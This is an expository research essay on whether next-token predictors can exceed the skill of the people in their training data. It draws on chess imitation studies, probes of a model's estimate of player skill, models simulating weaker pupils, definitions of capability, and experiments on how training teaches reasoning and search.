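For the harder case, Abreu and colleagues used questions that join two facts, such as a person's birthplace and the ruler of that place, when no single expert knew both. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, had learned nearly all the single facts and had seen 80,000 examples in which an expert joined two facts they knew. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, while simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rewording the facts in more varied ways raised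 the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%.

Of the three ways a model can outperform its sources, this comes closest to reasoning, and it worked least well. The model had learned both facts but usually failed to combine them when it had to answer immediately. The experiment also used one artificial world and a small model, and combining two facts is much simpler than inventing a new method of proof. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

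### Copying the moves without the planning

Earlier work had found that models trained to imitate stronger players can play worse than those players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, discussed Maia, chess networks that other researchers had trained to predict the moves of players at particular ratings. At low temperature, the weakest Maia networks seemed to outperform the players they copied, much like the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But Maia1900, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, fell hundreds of rating points short of them. Similarly, Go networks trained on the games of top players reached only a mid-expert level.

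A game record contains the moves played but not the calculations behind them or the alternatives the players rejected. Suppose a strong player sacrifices a knight because she has calculated a forced win six moves later. In most positions that look similar, giving up the knight would lose, so a network that can't detect what makes this one different will give the move a low probability. Lowering the temperature then makes the problem worse by suppressing the correct but unusual move along with the blunders. Even if the program samples the sacrifice, the network still has to find each move that follows, since one ordinary move would leave it a knight down without compensation.

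Jacob and colleagues tested whether explicit planning would close the gap. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations of a game many times before choosing a move. At each position it explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, and P is the probability that the copying network gives it. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The larger c is, the more the search follows the human habits in P rather than the estimated results in Q.

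With only 50 such explorations per move, search made the networks both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Maia1900's accuracy in predicting the moves of players at its own level rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For Maia1100, the best improvement was from 51.1% to 51.3%. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better.

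Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so explicit planning helps more when the network is copying them. Maia1900's record fits this explanation, since it kept up with the players it imitates in bullet chess, where people have very little time to plan, but not in slower games. This evidence is indirect, because Jacob and colleagues didn't test the improved networks against people, and search can help for reasons that have little to do with how people think, such as catching a network's own blunders.

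### Newer tests

These experiments used small networks, and later chess models are much stronger. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 on 15 billion examples of positions and moves. The model reached a grandmaster-level rating against people online without searching during play. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), models with up to 240 million parameters did better still after training on games that AlphaZero played against itself.

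So a network can play chess very well without searching ahead. But Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs to predict how Stockfish rated each move, and Stockfish produced those ratings by searching, so the training data contained the results of planning that human game records leave out. These networks are evidence that a forward pass can hold a great deal of chess skill, but they don't show that a network would acquire it from the games of ordinary players, or that it would surpass the player it learned from.

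*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) examines whether a model needs examples of a skill to acquire it, which is a smaller version of the same question. The researchers trained a chess model on complete games but left every move made in reply to check out of the loss. Training therefore never corrected the model's replies to check, although the model could read such replies earlier in a game.

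The resulting model put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But in positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply it rated most likely was the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned how to choose among replies almost entirely from the rest of the game, without learning that a reply was required. Once the researchers put the missing examples back, it began to learn the rule quickly.

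The result depends on the skill. When the researchers did the same with SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, a model that had never received a correction on closing a ring of atoms gave the closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. A chess rating would also not separate knowing the rules from choosing good moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) measures the two separately, on boards unlike those in training, which is a better way to find out what a model has learned beyond the games it copied.

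### What sets the limit?

Imitating people does not in general limit a text predictor to their ability, but the predictor has other limits, which we can tell apart by changing one factor at a time.

If the same trained network does better at a lower temperature or with search, the limit was in how a program used its predictions. This was true of the model that learned from players rated up to 1000, and of Maia1900. The case of the model that learned from players rated up to 1500 is less clear. A lower temperature did not make it better than the players it learned from, but a larger network might have learned more from the same games, so the games themselves may not have been the limit.

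The network's own limits prevent it from factoring large numbers. The training text contains the right answers, and each example would correct the network's guess, but no known method could factor the numbers in the steps available to the network. More data of the same kind would only help it memorise particular cases.

Training data limits a predictor when nothing in the data distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If everyone who writes about a subject shares a false belief, and no recorded observation contradicts it, a better predictor will reproduce the belief more faithfully. Recorded results can help, because they come from the world and not only from people's opinions. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi argued that a good enough predictor trained on chess records that name the winner before the moves could play at a superhuman level when told that its side wins.

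This would probably help less than he expected. Suppose 90% of players choose a move that wins 40% of the time, and 10% choose a better one that wins 80% of the time. The better move then appears in 0.08 / (0.36 + 0.08), or about 18%, of the games won. Announcing the win makes the better move more likely, but the usual move is still more likely than the better one, so sampling at a low temperature would still select it.

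Most text is richer than a chess record because people often write down some of their reasoning. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. In his example, a model can either predict the outcome of a news story directly or predict a person thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down. He thought each method would be better in some ways, since models learn a lot about news stories that people never put into words.

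In 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the original question academic because developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. A current chatbot's performance is therefore poor evidence of what a model can achieve by predicting human text alone.

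## How does a simulated agent's skill differ from the model's own?

A model that can outplay the people it learned from may still write weak moves if the game so far looks like a weak player's. Strong and weak authors continue the same text differently, so a good predictor has to estimate the author's skill. The simulated agent then plays at roughly the estimated level, even if the model would play better in another context.

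### Estimating an author's skill

Suppose that 20% of the players in a collection of games are experts, who find a good move 90% of the time. The rest are novices, who find one 50% of the time. Before it has seen any moves, a perfect predictor puts the chance that the next move is good at

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Now the player makes five good moves in a row. An expert does this with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a novice with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Bayes' rule gives

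P(expert | five good moves) = (0.2 × 0.9⁵) / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.83

The chance that the next move is good rises to 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.5, which is also about 83%. If the sixth move is a blunder, the chance that the player is an expert drops to 49%, and the chance of a good seventh move drops to 69%. Each good move multiplies the odds of an expert by 1.8 and each bad one divides them by 5, so one blunder cancels nearly three good moves.

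The network's weights stayed the same during those five moves, so it did not learn any chess, although its play improved much as a learner's might. No run of good moves can push the prediction above 90%, the rate at which the experts find good moves.

Since sampled moves count as evidence too, a predictor that happens to sample two early blunders will continue the game as a novice would. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns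 in more than half of its runs.

Models often get worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and compare it to a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

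We would expect this if the model were estimating an author's skill, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the chess example, some rollouts drift towards expert play and others towards novice play, but the average share of good moves stays at 58% regardless of rollout length. In Sinha and colleagues' task, by contrast, average accuracy fell. One possible reason is that a real network also makes mistakes because of its own limits. If it then treats those mistakes as evidence about the author's skill, it will become less accurate than its limits alone would make it.

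Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. In models without such reasoning, deleting the history also reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their own work did not fully remove it.

### A chess model's estimate of its player

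Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for an estimate of skill inside a network. He trained a 16-layer, 50-million-parameter transformer on 16 million Lichess games. Like Zhang and colleagues' chess models, it was given the moves but no board or ratings, and it processed them one character at a time. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

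Karvonen then trained linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. His best probe identified what was on a given square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a probe on the same network with random weights. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. This comparison excludes the players in between, who made up most of the data. When Karvonen tried to predict exact ratings instead, the average error was 150 points, only moderately better than the random network's 215.

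To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen changed its activations, much as Andreas had set the starting state of his encyclopedia model. When Karvonen erased a piece from the model's internal board but left the text alone, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, up from about 41% without this edit.

For skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave a vector v, which he added to the activations x at several layers while the model played:

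x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α makes the model play worse. Karvonen tested this from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table shows the model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish across 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
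| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen suggests that the random moves lead the model to continue the game as if weak players were playing. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. Adding the skill vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6, so that model could play these positions much better than it had.

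The score was still well below the 69.6% that the model achieved from the normal start. The network may also be worse at positions that arise from random moves, which are unlike those in the training games. From the normal start, adding skill helped very little, probably because the simulated player was already about as good as the network. The average player in the data had a rating of 1690, which was higher than the model could reach.

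The losses after subtracting the skill vector are harder to interpret, because almost any damage to a network would make it lose more games. Karvonen guarded against such damage by requiring that over 98% of the moves remain legal. But we can't tell from a score whether the weakened model played like weak human players.

### Playing a child

We can describe a less able person in a language model's prompt. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one of the two tasks, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet take into account that Maxi didn't see the chocolate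 move. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four.

In general, older simulated children answered correctly more often and used longer sentences. GPT-4 was an exception in the chocolate task, where it often answered correctly even when simulating a one-year-old. It simulated children more convincingly if it first had to explain how children's understanding of other minds develops.

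Playing down an ability is itself a task that a model can fail at. In one conversation, a model playing a two-year-old gave the right answer to a test, "Cupboard!" It then added that a child of this age does not yet understand that other people have different beliefs, and would therefore say the cupboard. The model described the child's limitation correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the simulated child passed the test.

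Later tests suggest that assistants often do fail at it. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. Their prompt described a typical pupil of 10 or 11 and warned that the pupil might not always answer correctly. The real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash were among the highest scorers. Random guessing matched the pupils' score distribution more closely than any of the models did.

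Some of this mismatch is expected, because a model playing one typical pupil should vary less than a whole population. The high average is harder to explain. Suppose a model matched the pupils by giving the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 68.7%. At the temperature of 0.7 that Balog and Bakken used, it would answer correctly about 75% of the time, still far below 95%.

Balog and Bakken matched the real pupils more closely by restricting the information available to the model. Their model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then answers from those statements alone. It makes mistakes because it lacks some of the information, so it no longer has to imagine lacking it.

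*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. A written profile specified what each pupil knew and which misconceptions it had to keep. The researchers chose 130 conversations in which the simulated pupil departed from its profile at least once. In a lesson on subtraction with borrowing, 66.9% of the departures showed knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had.

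Xu and colleagues then recreated these moments with several models. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile 61.7% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88.3% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. The added conversation made the simulation less convincing, although we might expect a longer record of a weak pupil to help. Xu and colleagues suggest that in conversation the teacher's questions also push the model toward giving helpful answers. Some earlier replies may also have been too good, which would be evidence of an able pupil.

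More capable models generally kept to Xu and colleagues' profiles better, but they were slightly less realistic in Balog and Bakken's test. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' profiles stated what the pupil did not know, whereas Balog and Bakken's prompt gave little more than an age and a school year, so the model had to guess the pupil's limits. A stronger model could be better at following stated limits without being better at guessing them. The cases in the subtraction lesson also came from GPT-5.3-chat's failures, which makes that model look worse than the others.

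A model simulating students can match the number of mistakes they make more easily than the kind. *SWIM* (2026) compares real and simulated student essays. A prompted Claude model came close to weak writers' overall rate of grammatical errors, but mainly by making too many spelling and capitalisation mistakes, and its sentences were too simple. A model with extra training for the task wrote sentences of more realistic complexity but made too few grammatical errors, with a rate 84% below the real one for weak essays and 5% below it for strong ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated errors were more varied on the problems that students struggled with most, but also less like real students' errors.

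These results come almost entirely from models with post-training, which rewards helpful and correct answers. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes base models as prone to shift between voices and personalities, while assistants keep to a role more firmly. Milička and colleagues suspected that post-training had made GPT-4 too accurate and thought a base model might do better, but they had no access to a base version of GPT-4. The difficulty of getting an assistant to play a weak pupil therefore does not show that text prediction itself favours able characters.

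### Defining the model's own skill

Milička and colleagues conclude that a test of a language model measures a persona, and partly the examiner's ability to describe the right one. This is a useful warning, but they acknowledge that the network still limits what any persona can do. If no prompt gets a network to factor large numbers, we would naturally say the model can't factor them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that researchers were testing models for capabilities without asking what it means for a model to have one.

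We can define a model's skill in at least three ways. Write S(θ, p) for the share of a set of questions that a network with weights θ answers correctly after a prompt p, and p₀ for an ordinary prompt that just asks the question. Then:

default skill = S(θ, p₀)

prompted skill = the highest S(θ, p) over all allowed prompts p

trained skill = the highest S(θ′, p₀) over all weights θ′ that a small amount of training can reach

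Default skill is what a model shows when the user makes no special effort. Prompted skill needs a rule about which prompts are allowed, because a prompt that contains the answers would make any model look skilled. One reasonable rule is that the same prompt must work for many questions its author hasn't seen. Trained skill needs a limit on the training, or it would include everything the network could learn.

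Other definitions are stricter about reliability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a behaviour as a capability only if it survives small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or a change to the activations can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success on a problem to exceed a fixed threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Pass@k is a much looser measure, since it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

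The players from the worked example show how much the three definitions can differ. Suppose a network predicts the players' moves perfectly, and the test is whether it chooses a good move at temperature 1.

With no history, the network chooses a good move 58% of the time, which is its default skill. If the prompt begins with ten good moves by one player, the chance that the player is an expert rises to about 99%, and the network chooses a good move almost 90% of the time. No prompt of this kind can raise that rate above 90%, because no group of players in the data plays good moves more often than that. The network's prompted skill is therefore about 90%, while a novice it simulates plays good moves only 50% of the time.

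We could measure the network's trained skill by training it briefly on a few hundred positions, each followed by the move that experts play most often. The network already gives that move a probability of 90% when it is predicting an expert, so it only has to learn to write that move every time, whoever seems to be playing. If it also does so in new positions, its trained skill is close to 100%.

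The few hundred training examples may have taught the network to play chess. We can test this by training a network that has never seen a chess game on the same examples. If it still plays very badly, most of the first network's skill must have come from its earlier training. This is harder to establish in a real model, where brief training may both bring out an old ability and add something new.

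After random opening moves, Karvonen's larger model scored 16.7% by default and 43.2% with the skill vector added. Karvonen points out that adding the vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as adding it to the layer's bias terms, which are set in training. His change amounts to editing a few thousand of the model's 50 million parameters. Light training might make a similarly small edit, although he computed this one directly rather than by gradient descent. A prompt and a change of weights may thus affect the same internal estimate of the player.

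Any measurement of prompted or trained skill is only a lower bound, because researchers can't try every prompt or every short course of training. A later study may find a better prompt or course of training for the same original model.

### The case against testing base models

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, criticises a common way of measuring default skill. Researchers give a base model a question, take the first few tokens after "Answer:" as its answer, and treat wrong answers as failures of reasoning. But pretraining rewards plausible text, and a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong. A base model might likewise write "C" and then explain why C is incorrect, and a program that reads only the "C" would record a mistake.

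Chan and colleagues compare testing a base model's reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell men from women. If the classifier did worse on older patients, we couldn't conclude that a similar classifier trained to recognise sex would have the same bias. They argue that an apparent bias in a base model's reasoning may likewise not persist once post-training has rewarded correct answers.

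Right answers may not show reasoning. Earlier research found two simple mechanisms in language models. One picks out the name that has appeared only once in the text, and the other copies the words that followed a name the last time it appeared. Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the two mechanisms together produce "Sam made dinner", a valid conclusion, because Sam's name has appeared only once. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, they produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam may make dinner even if Ann hasn't had lunch.

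Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models produced the expected completion for most prompts of both forms. If the test had contained only the valid form, they would have appeared to be good at logic.

This is good evidence that we can learn little from success on the valid form, but it doesn't show why the models wrote what they did. Chan and colleagues recorded the outputs and did not check whether the two mechanisms had produced them. People also make this mistake, so a network that could distinguish the two forms might still write "Ann had lunch" if it was predicting what a careless author would write.

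The paper goes too far in calling valid conclusions coincidental by-products of training. When an author reasons well, the next token often depends on what logically follows, so a network that can work this out will have a lower loss. In reply to a related objection, Chan and colleagues argue that even high-quality training data can still include examples of bad reasoning, whereas post-training data is deliberately selected for good answers. That shows that plausible text can be incorrect, but plausibility and correctness still overlap a great deal.

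They recommend testing post-trained models, or at least making sure that a base model is attempting the question. They accept that prompts or changes to the activations can help with this, and that a base model's test scores are useful for predicting its scores after post-training. But if the scores then go up, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from more consistent attempts to answer.

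Post-training doesn't completely remove the problem. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, some of the models that made more mistakes after an error-filled history had been instruction-tuned, so an assistant's wrong answer may still be partly a continuation of the text before it.

### What failure and success prove

A wrong answer is stronger evidence that a network lacks a skill when a network with the skill would rarely give that answer. Suppose a network that can add fractions would still write a wrong sum in the confused student's forum post 95% of the time, and a network that can't would do so 99% of the time. A wrong sum then multiplies the odds that the skill is missing by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence. In a textbook's answer key, the first network might be wrong 10% of the time and the second 95% of the time, so a single wrong sum there would multiply the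 odds by 9.5.

Even in the student's post, a right answer can be evidence that the network has the skill. On the same figures, a network with the skill answers correctly there 5% of the time and a network without it 1% of the time, so a right answer multiplies the odds that the network has the skill by 5. In the answer key, a right answer multiplies those odds by 18. A prompt can easily hide a skill that the network has, but it can't make up for a missing one unless it contains the answer or the method.

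To show that a model lacks a skill, researchers need to see it fail across many favourable prompts, and preferably after light training too. Such failures make the skill's absence more likely, but researchers can never rule out that an untried prompt would bring it out.

Success shows that the network can produce the right answer under the test's conditions, but not how it does so. The figure of 18 was based on the assumption that a network without the skill would rarely be right. A network that only copies names and phrases gets nearly all of Chan and colleagues' valid prompts right, so a correct answer on those prompts is almost no evidence of logic. A better test uses pairs of questions on which the shortcut and the valid inference lead to different answers, in a prompt that makes clear that the author is careful.

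## How can next-token training teach reasoning that the text leaves out?

A prompt can bring out a skill only if training has already built it. How training builds reasoning is puzzling, because people mostly publish results. A published proof omits failed approaches, and an exam answer omits the sums the student did in her head. Similarly, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that chat logs record what users say but generally leave out why they say it and how they interpret the replies.

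Textbooks work through examples, and programmers publish code that spells out every step of a calculation. But a network also has to predict a great deal of text whose writers left out their reasoning.

### What the loss can reward

In the sentence "We ordered 17 boxes of 23 tiles, so 391 tiles arrived," the writer multiplied 17 by 23 but left out the working. If 391 is a single token, pretraining scores only the probability that the network gave it. But backpropagation adjusts every layer that contributed to the prediction. If a computation inside the network multiplies the two numbers and this makes 391 more likely, training will strengthen that computation, even though the text doesn't show it.

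Training can also build such a calculation gradually, because each part of the multiplication lowers the loss before the rest is learned. A network that assigns equal probability to all 900 three-digit numbers has a loss of ln 900, or about 6.8 nats, on this token. If it learns to get the last digit from 7 × 3, only 90 candidates remain and the loss falls to about 4.5 nats. Learning to estimate the size of the product lowers it further.

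In some calculations, getting a single step right doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a calculation has four steps, and the network could use any of ten operations at each one. If each correct operation lowers the loss by itself, a learner needs at most 40 trials to find all four. If the loss falls only when all four are right, it may need 10,000. Gradient descent doesn't try operations one by one, but it does need a slope to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) proved in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn an all-or-nothing task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

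The loss is also the same for two methods that always give the same predictions, like Ana's and Ben's ways of working out 17 × 6 when neither makes a mistake. Representing a mathematician's failed attempts helps prediction only if they left some trace in the published proof, such as an oddly cautious lemma. Gradient descent can therefore find reasoning that does the same job as the author's, but the loss doesn't favor the author's own reasoning when both predict the same text.

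### Joining facts that no document joins

Text also leaves out conclusions that nobody has drawn. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why writing out steps should help a language model, since the steps add no new data. One of their examples is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages on countries don't usually describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on these pages might struggle to answer immediately but do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

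If A affects C only through B, the rule for combining the two facts is

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Suppose A, B and C are each true half the time, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. When A is true, C is true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that has never seen A and C together may predict C at its overall rate of 50%. If it first samples a value for B and then predicts C, its estimates for C will average 82%.

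Prystawski and colleagues proved a similar result for a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighbours together. Their proof adds a term to the loss that pulls predictions towards equal probabilities, so predicting one variable directly from a distant one gives no information about how the two are related. Predicting it through the variables between them preserves part of the true relationship.

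They then tested the idea with networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influence others. For each of ten such networks, they generated a million lists of values, with entries such as "X42=1", and trained a small transformer on them. In the main condition, each list covered only variables close to one another in the network. They also chose 25 pairs of variables that were informative about each other and never put both members of a pair in the same list.

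The models estimated probabilities for these pairs much better when they first wrote values for relevant intermediate variables. They did about as well when they chose the variables themselves as when the researchers chose the ideal ones. Writing values for irrelevant variables did not help.

Two comparisons show that this depended on the training data. When each list held nearly all the variables, writing steps did not help substantially. When the lists grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models did not reliably learn the individual links they needed to chain together. Models also needed less training with local lists. With written steps, a model trained on local lists came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed more than three times as much training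 to predict as well without written steps.

This is a convincing account of how a model can reach a conclusion missing from its training text, and it fits Abreu and colleagues' finding that a model joined two facts far more often when it wrote down the intermediate fact. But every list in the experiment began by naming its last variable as the target, so the models had a million examples of facts leading up to a stated goal. Ordinary documents seldom have such a label. Prystawski and colleagues also note that people often reason with abstract principles, whereas their models worked only with particular values.

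### Tracing answers back to documents

Experiments with artificial data can't tell us what a large model learned from real text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and estimated which pretraining documents had influenced their answers. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare, which costs far too much. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

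influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L is the loss on the document, and θ is the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A document scores high if giving it more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

They ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For the reasoning questions, the models wrote out their steps as they calculated expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, found the slope of a line through two points, or solved a linear equation.

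For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find documents in the sample that gave the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these ranked below the top 500.

The influential documents more often showed a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 with the smaller one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap.

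Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. The main doubt is that the researchers examined only a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training data, which may not include the documents that mattered most. They think this unlikely, partly because the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. However, they found that the layout of the steps explained some of the overlap. Their method also makes strong simplifications, such as treating the attention heads as fixed, and the overlap appeared only between questions of the same type. The results are evidence that the models learned a method for slopes, but weaker evidence that they had any general ability to reason.

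These procedures appeared in the training text, so the study mainly explains how models learn reasoning that some of the text includes. It may also help explain how they predict text that leaves the steps out. A network that has learned to multiply from worked examples could use the same method, without writing out the steps, to predict 391 in the sentence about tiles. Ruis and colleagues did not test this, since their models wrote out their steps.

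*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract data generated by simple procedures improved their later training on ordinary language, code or maths. This supports the view that skill with procedures carries over from one kind of data to another, even from data that no human wrote.

### Learning the path without the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed an easy task that ordinary next-token training fails to teach. It uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate branches lead out from a central start node. The prompt lists the graph's links in random order and names a goal at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal.

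The easy method is to start at the goal and follow the links back. This requires no choices, because each node on a branch has only one node before it. But the path is written in the opposite direction, and the text leaves out the backward tracing.

Teacher forcing then gives the model a way to avoid that work, because the input at each position includes the correct path so far. Once the first node of the branch is in the input, the model can find the link that starts at the current node and copy the node at its other end. It can predict almost the whole path this way without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

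The network needs the goal only to choose the branch. Once the shortcut has removed the loss on the later nodes, the network has to learn the whole procedure of tracing back from the goal using only the loss on the token that picks the branch. Partial progress doesn't reduce that loss, because a network that traces three links correctly and gets the fourth wrong is no better at choosing the branch.

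On new graphs with five branches, the trained models chose the right branch about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, even though they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. The new graphs had the same shape and size as the training graphs. GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained, failed like the models trained from scratch, and so did Mamba, which is not a transformer.

To check that the models used the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

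Training on the same paths written backwards, from goal to start, greatly raised accuracy, even for models trained from scratch. The reversed answer contains the same information, but each step follows easily from the last, so writing out the path also supplies the missing reasoning.

The researchers also tried "teacherless training", which replaces the correct path in the input with copies of an uninformative token. Most models could not fit the training data under this harder condition, but some solved the easier graphs. On one of these, GPT-2 Large first learned the nodes nearest the goal, then those farther back. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the method as inconsistent but cites its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

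In the star task, the network goes wrong at the first step because it never learned how to choose a branch. This differs from the build-up of small errors over a long rollout, many of which a program could repair by checking the text and going back. A program could still try all five branches in the star task, but then the program would be doing the search instead of the network.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories present the same difficulty. A novelist may decide on a character's past before writing the conflict that this past will later resolve. A model that is always given the true earlier chapters can learn to write a resolution that fits them without learning to set one up in advance. But real text offers more help than the star graphs do, since reviews, plot summaries and writers' notes discuss how stories fit together.

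### Search learned from answers alone

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Kim, He and colleagues trained small transformers on the hard choice by itself. Given a graph with a start and a goal, the model had to output only the next node on a path between them. It had no earlier steps to copy from and saw no examples of searching. The graphs had at most 41 nodes and were more varied than star graphs. The main models saw 883 million examples, more than 4,000 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used.

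The outcome depended on how the researchers generated the training graphs. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers trained another model on graphs where every lookahead distance was equally common, and they removed cues that would have let it guess. That model was almost perfect on every type of graph they tried. When the training examples required at most 12 steps of lookahead, the model could manage 13 and 14 but no more.

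The researchers examined the trained network and found that it searches from every node at once. For each node, it stores which other nodes can be reached from it, and each layer combines these records. If the network has stored that node 1 leads to node 3 and node 3 leads to node 5, the next layer can add that node 1 leads to node 5. If the distance covered doubles at every layer, four layers cover 16 steps.

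Gradient descent found this algorithm even though the data contained only answers. The network learned a method that suits its layers, whereas a person would probably have followed one route at a time with a finger.

It is less clear why these models succeeded where the models in the star task failed. They had far more data, and every position could use information from the whole input, which most language models don't allow. The mixture of distances may also have helped, because a network that can look only one step ahead already gets the easiest examples right, and training can build on that. In each star experiment, all the branches had the same length, so there were no easier graphs to start from.

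Kim, He and colleagues also found that larger graphs were harder to learn and that adding parameters did not solve the problem. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to teach, but it still did poorly on larger graphs. They infer that making transformers bigger will not by itself produce reliable search. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from very small models trained on one task. A large language model can also learn from text about searching and planning.

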